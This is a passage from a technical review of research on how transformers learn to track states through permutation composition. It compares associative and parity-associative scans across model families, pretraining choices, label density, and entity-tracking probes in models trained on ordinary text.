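Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned. Within each family and type of starting weights, the proportions on S3 were similar across sizes. The MIT article infers that fine-tuning much larger models, such as GPT-4.1, would probably give similar results. That is a long extrapolation from small models on synthetic data, as the article acknowledges. The result also may not apply to much smaller models. Zhang and Li's narrow networks with 4 to 12 layers learned no associative scan on S5, so size matters at least for whether a network can learn the task.

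### Architecture and starting weights

The clearest differences came from the combination of model family and starting weights.

| Model family | Starting weights | Mechanism learned on S3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | trained on ordinary text | about evenly split |
| GPT-2 | random | about evenly split |
| Pythia | trained on ordinary text | mostly associative |
| Pythia | random | mostly parity-associative |

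Neither factor has a fixed effect. Pretraining on text shifts the usual outcome towards the associative scan in Pythia but leaves it unchanged in GPT-2. The two families were also pretrained on different text, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining data.

Li and colleagues list three architectural differences that might affect which mechanism a model learns: how the model encodes position, whether attention and the feed-forward step run in sequence, and whether the input and output layers share weights. They did not test these differences separately, so the reasoning about each one below is conjecture.

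GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the input. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares, so a head's weights can depend directly on the distance between two positions. A scan fetches from a fixed distance back, which rotary embeddings make easy to express for all positions at once. But Pythia favours the parity-associative scan when trained from random weights, the opposite of what we would expect if this difference decided the outcome.

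Pythia's parallel layers double the depth that each pairwise join needs. With fewer layers to spare, parity might be much easier to learn than long products for a randomly initialised Pythia model, which fits the results from random weights. However, a parity-associative scan needs just as many joins, so the shortage of layers could explain only why parity comes first. Pretrained Pythia models have the same parallel layers but mostly learn the associative scan.

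GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, while Pythia uses a separate matrix for each. If actions and states share tokens, GPT-2 therefore uses the same vector to represent an action and to score the matching state. It is hard to say which mechanism this would favour.

An experiment that varied the three features one at a time could settle the matter. With two options for each feature, there are eight architectures, few enough to train at this scale. In Zhang and Li's controls, which offer a partial comparison, GPT-2 and Llama versions stopped at the level of parity or a similar class, as did their main Pythia model. In small networks, then, the tendency is not specific to one design.

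### Steering networks towards one mechanism

Li and colleagues then changed what networks learned before, or alongside, the main task.

| Change to training | Networks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction on topic-model documents first | GPT-2 and Pythia, random weights | always associative |
| Next-token prediction on random permutations first | control runs | proportions unchanged |
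| Parity prediction first | GPT-2 and Pythia, random weights; pretrained Pythia | parity-associative |
| Extra parity loss at an early layer | trained on S3 | parity-associative |
| Sequences of 10, 25, 50, then 100 actions | five GPT-2 runs | 2 associative, 3 parity-associative |

In the parity experiment, the researchers first trained the whole model to output 1 for an odd state and 0 for an even one, then switched to the usual task. The result for Pythia trained from random weights is weak evidence, because those models mostly learned the parity-associative scan anyway. The change in GPT-2 is more informative because its runs were otherwise evenly split between the two scans. The strongest evidence comes from pretrained Pythia, which usually learns the associative scan but consistently learned the parity-associative one after parity training. Learning parity early is therefore enough to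 produce the parity-associative pattern, even in a model that would normally learn the associative scan.

For the extra parity loss, Li and colleagues attached a linear classifier to an early layer, such as layer 3, and trained the network so that the classifier could predict the parity from that layer. In a second version, the classifier had to predict the parity and the position's own action together. Both versions also consistently led models to learn the parity-associative scan, but models trained with the second typically generalised better.

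The algebra of S3 suggests a reason. A position needs only its running parity and its own action to convert that action into a signed rotation, but a loss on parity alone does not train the network to keep the action readable. Some of these networks may therefore have added up signed rotations at a fixed depth instead of scanning. Accuracy curves would not distinguish the two methods, because parity comes first in both, but prefix patching on same-parity pairs would.

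Li and colleagues expected training on short sequences first to favour the associative scan, reasoning that parity is less useful when sequences are short. This training order had no obvious effect. But with only five runs, of which two learned the associative scan, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so the experiment could have missed even a large change.

The loss calculation also suggests why the plan might fail. Once a network tracks 25 actions perfectly, knowing the parity no longer reduces the loss at those positions. Training on 50 actions adds 25 positions whose states the network may not be able to compute, and knowing the parity again reduces the loss by 0.69 at each. The short stages would then only postpone the choice of mechanism, which is consistent with the runs diverging only at the 50-action stage.

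### Why topic documents might favour the scan

Li and colleagues trained networks from random weights to predict the next token in documents generated by a topic model, then trained them on S3 composition. The topic model had four topics, each a probability distribution over the six permutations of S3. Each 100-token document had its own mixture of topics, and each token was generated by sampling a topic from the mixture and then a permutation from that topic. This first stage of training involved no products or states. All of the networks learned the associative scan, and a second set of topics gave the same result.

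The table lists the two most common permutations in each topic, along with the share of the topic that consists of odd permutations.

| Topic | First set | Odd share | Second set | Odd share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 321 (85%), 132 (11%) | 96% | 123 (93%), 321 (7%) | 7% |
| 2 | 213 (66%), 123 (34%) | 66% | 321 (75%), 312 (25%) | 75% |
| 3 | 213 (94%), 312 (4%) | 96% | 123 (50%), 213 (46%) | 48% |
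| 4 | 213 (71%), 321 (29%) | over 99% | 123 (66%), 213 (34%) | 34% |

On average, 89% of the tokens in the first set are odd, compared with 41% in the second. Both sets had the same effect, so a skewed proportion of odd permutations cannot explain it.

The result is also surprising because one might expect topic-model documents to favour parity. The best prediction of the next token in these documents depends only on how often each permutation has appeared so far, not on the order, so heads that average over all earlier positions are useful. Counting odd actions requires much the same averaging.

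Li and colleagues do not explain the effect. One conjecture is that topics make the internal vectors of permutations that occur in the same documents more similar. A topic that mixes 123 and 213 pairs an even permutation with an odd one, which could make parity harder to read from those vectors. This fits the second set, where each topic mixes the two parities at least slightly, but it fits the first set poorly, because three of its topics are almost entirely odd.

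A more general possibility is that topic documents teach the network to represent each permutation separately and to output permutations as tokens. It would then learn its first exact products sooner, before it comes to rely on parity. The control is consistent with this idea. When Li and colleagues replaced the topic documents with uniformly random permutations, the proportions did not change, and predicting random tokens gives a network no reason to distinguish one permutation from another.

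One weakness of the control is that a network can learn to predict uniformly random tokens almost immediately, after which its weights should change little. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of topics from the effect of any substantial training before the main task. Pretraining on documents with a different structure, such as ones in which each token depends on the previous one, would help separate these effects. So would training parity probes on the networks after the topic stage, before they train on products.

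Next-token prediction alone cannot explain a preference for the associative scan, because text pretraining is also next-token prediction and it left GPT-2 evenly split between the associative and parity-associative scans.

### Which networks find the sign at all

In all these experiments, the model received a label at every position. *Ceiling of a Task* shows how much depends on these labels. It trained four-layer transformers on S5 from random weights, with 512 numbers per position, rotary embeddings and a label at every position. The networks answered in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

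| Sequence length | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds that learned the sign | 2 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

The networks that learned parity scored 1.46% to 2.00% on the final state, close to the 1.67% that parity alone allows. The others scored 0.68% to 0.96%, close to blind guessing. One further seed at length 64 fell in between. The failures at length 256 probably come from too little training, since accuracy fell there even on groups in which order does not matter. The other lengths have too few seeds to show a trend.

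Unlike the networks of Li and colleagues, these either learned parity or learned nothing, because none of them could compute the final state of even 16 actions. The outcome still varied with the random seed, so chance affects whether a network learns parity as well as what it does afterwards.

The same four-layer design tracked about 30 actions exactly on A5, where every permutation is even. Parity doesn't seem to distract S5 networks from exact tracking, since the seeds that never learned parity tracked the states no better. S5 has four times as many pairs of permutations to multiply, which may be enough to explain the gap between A5 and S5.

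When the researchers removed the running labels and trained only on the final answer, no network learned to compute the sign at lengths 16 to 64. Even networks trained to predict only the sign stayed at chance level, with 48% to 50% accuracy. Neither training for 120,000 updates nor training on the sign before the product helped.

Parity is hard to learn from final answers because computing it for only some of the actions doesn't improve a network's predictions. Given the parity of 15 out of 16 actions, the final parity is still equally likely to be odd or even. Running labels help because each position can then extend the solution for an easier neighbouring position.

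Li and colleagues do not say whether they scored the parity at every position when they trained on parity first. Their networks learned parity without difficulty, whereas sign-first training failed in *Ceiling of a Task*, which suggests that Li and colleagues did score it at every position.

Running labels do not guarantee success either. On the plain parity task, 15 of 18 networks with running labels reached at least 99.7% accuracy, and the other three stayed at 50%. Without running labels, accuracy was 66% at length 8 and 50% at longer lengths.

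### Sparse labels in code

Text rarely gives the full state after every step. Siems and colleagues studied intermediate cases using traces of Python sessions, in which print statements show only part of the state of five variables.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter language model, on sessions of 64 commands, and varied the number of commands between prints from one to four. When each command swapped two variables, the model's accuracy dropped rapidly as prints became rarer. When each command applied an arbitrary permutation, the model did not learn the task.

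Each printed value in this format is a training label that the model has to predict, and it then stays in the input, where the model can read it later. Frequent prints therefore give more guidance and also shorten the problem, since the model can start from a recently printed value instead of from the beginning. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the labels never enter the input.

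This helps explain why swaps were easier. A swap leaves three of the five variables unchanged, so a recent print is often still correct, whereas a random permutation of five objects leaves only one in place on average. Success on swaps with frequent prints is therefore weak evidence that the model composes long sequences.

Siems and colleagues also trained an 18-layer transformer from random weights, in four stages of 15,000 sessions each. Sessions in the first stage had 8 commands with a print after each one, and those in the last had 64 commands with a print after every eighth. The transformer did not learn to track the state. A version of the recurrent model DeltaNet suited to state tracking did learn to from the same sessions, and it generalized to longer ones.

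Eight prints in each of 60,000 sessions give about 480,000 partial labels, whereas Li and colleagues trained on 90 million full labels, using each 20 times. So the failure does not show whether transformers need dense labels, many labels, or both. It does show that this transformer needed more help than DeltaNet, and that neither scan appears reliably under supervision closer to that of ordinary code.

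### Models trained on ordinary text

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that were not trained on permutations. The prompts describe seven boxes and their contents, followed by sentences about objects being put into boxes, removed or moved between them. Each prompt ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

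The researchers trained linear probes on the vectors at the last word of the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, probes predicted whether an object was in the queried box with almost 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object, regardless of which box was queried, stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned, against about 12% for guessing. The model apparently gathers the relevant facts when the question arrives and does not keep track of what every box contains. If it applied the operations one after another, earlier contents of the queried box would become readable in earlier layers, but they did not.

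Tang and colleagues contrast this with the layer-by-layer composition that Li and colleagues found. They suspect the results differ because their own sentences name the objects, which may remove the incentive to represent each change.

The structure of the task supports this explanation. Every operation names the object it affects, so an object's final place depends only on the last operation that mentions it. A model can answer by finding that operation, without composing anything. In permutation composition, an action such as 42315 names only positions, and an object's final place depends on every action in the sequence. The box results are therefore consistent with the scan. They show that models trained on text can avoid composition when a task allows it, but they don't show what the same models do when composition is required.

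The models also used a suboptimal lookup. Tang and colleagues found that when a sentence removes an object from a box, the models mark the object as removed, largely regardless of which box the sentence names. If the hat is in box 3 and the prompt says to remove the hat from box 0, nothing should change. In such cases, CodeLlama-13B left the object out of its box 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the object in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively, so the mark at least partly causes them. Like parity, this feature is easy to compute, ignores part of the input, and gives the right answer often enough that training does not remove it.

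*Ceiling of a Task* gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a problem that does require composition. It presented products in A5 as rotations of an object with 60 named orientations. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3.0% at any length from 4 to 16, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The models did equally badly on a group in which the order of the rotations does not matter. With written reasoning, the largest model solved 62% of the four-step problems.

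This result does not show that the models lack a scan, because the prompt format makes a scan harder than tracking the object step by step. For each rotation, the prompt lists the orientation that results from each of the 60 starting orientations. Step-by-step tracking takes one lookup per rotation, while combining two rotations in the middle of the sequence means combining two lists of 60 entries. A network trained on S3 or S5 has the group's multiplication rules stored in its weights, but a model given a new group in a prompt has to get the rules from the prompt.
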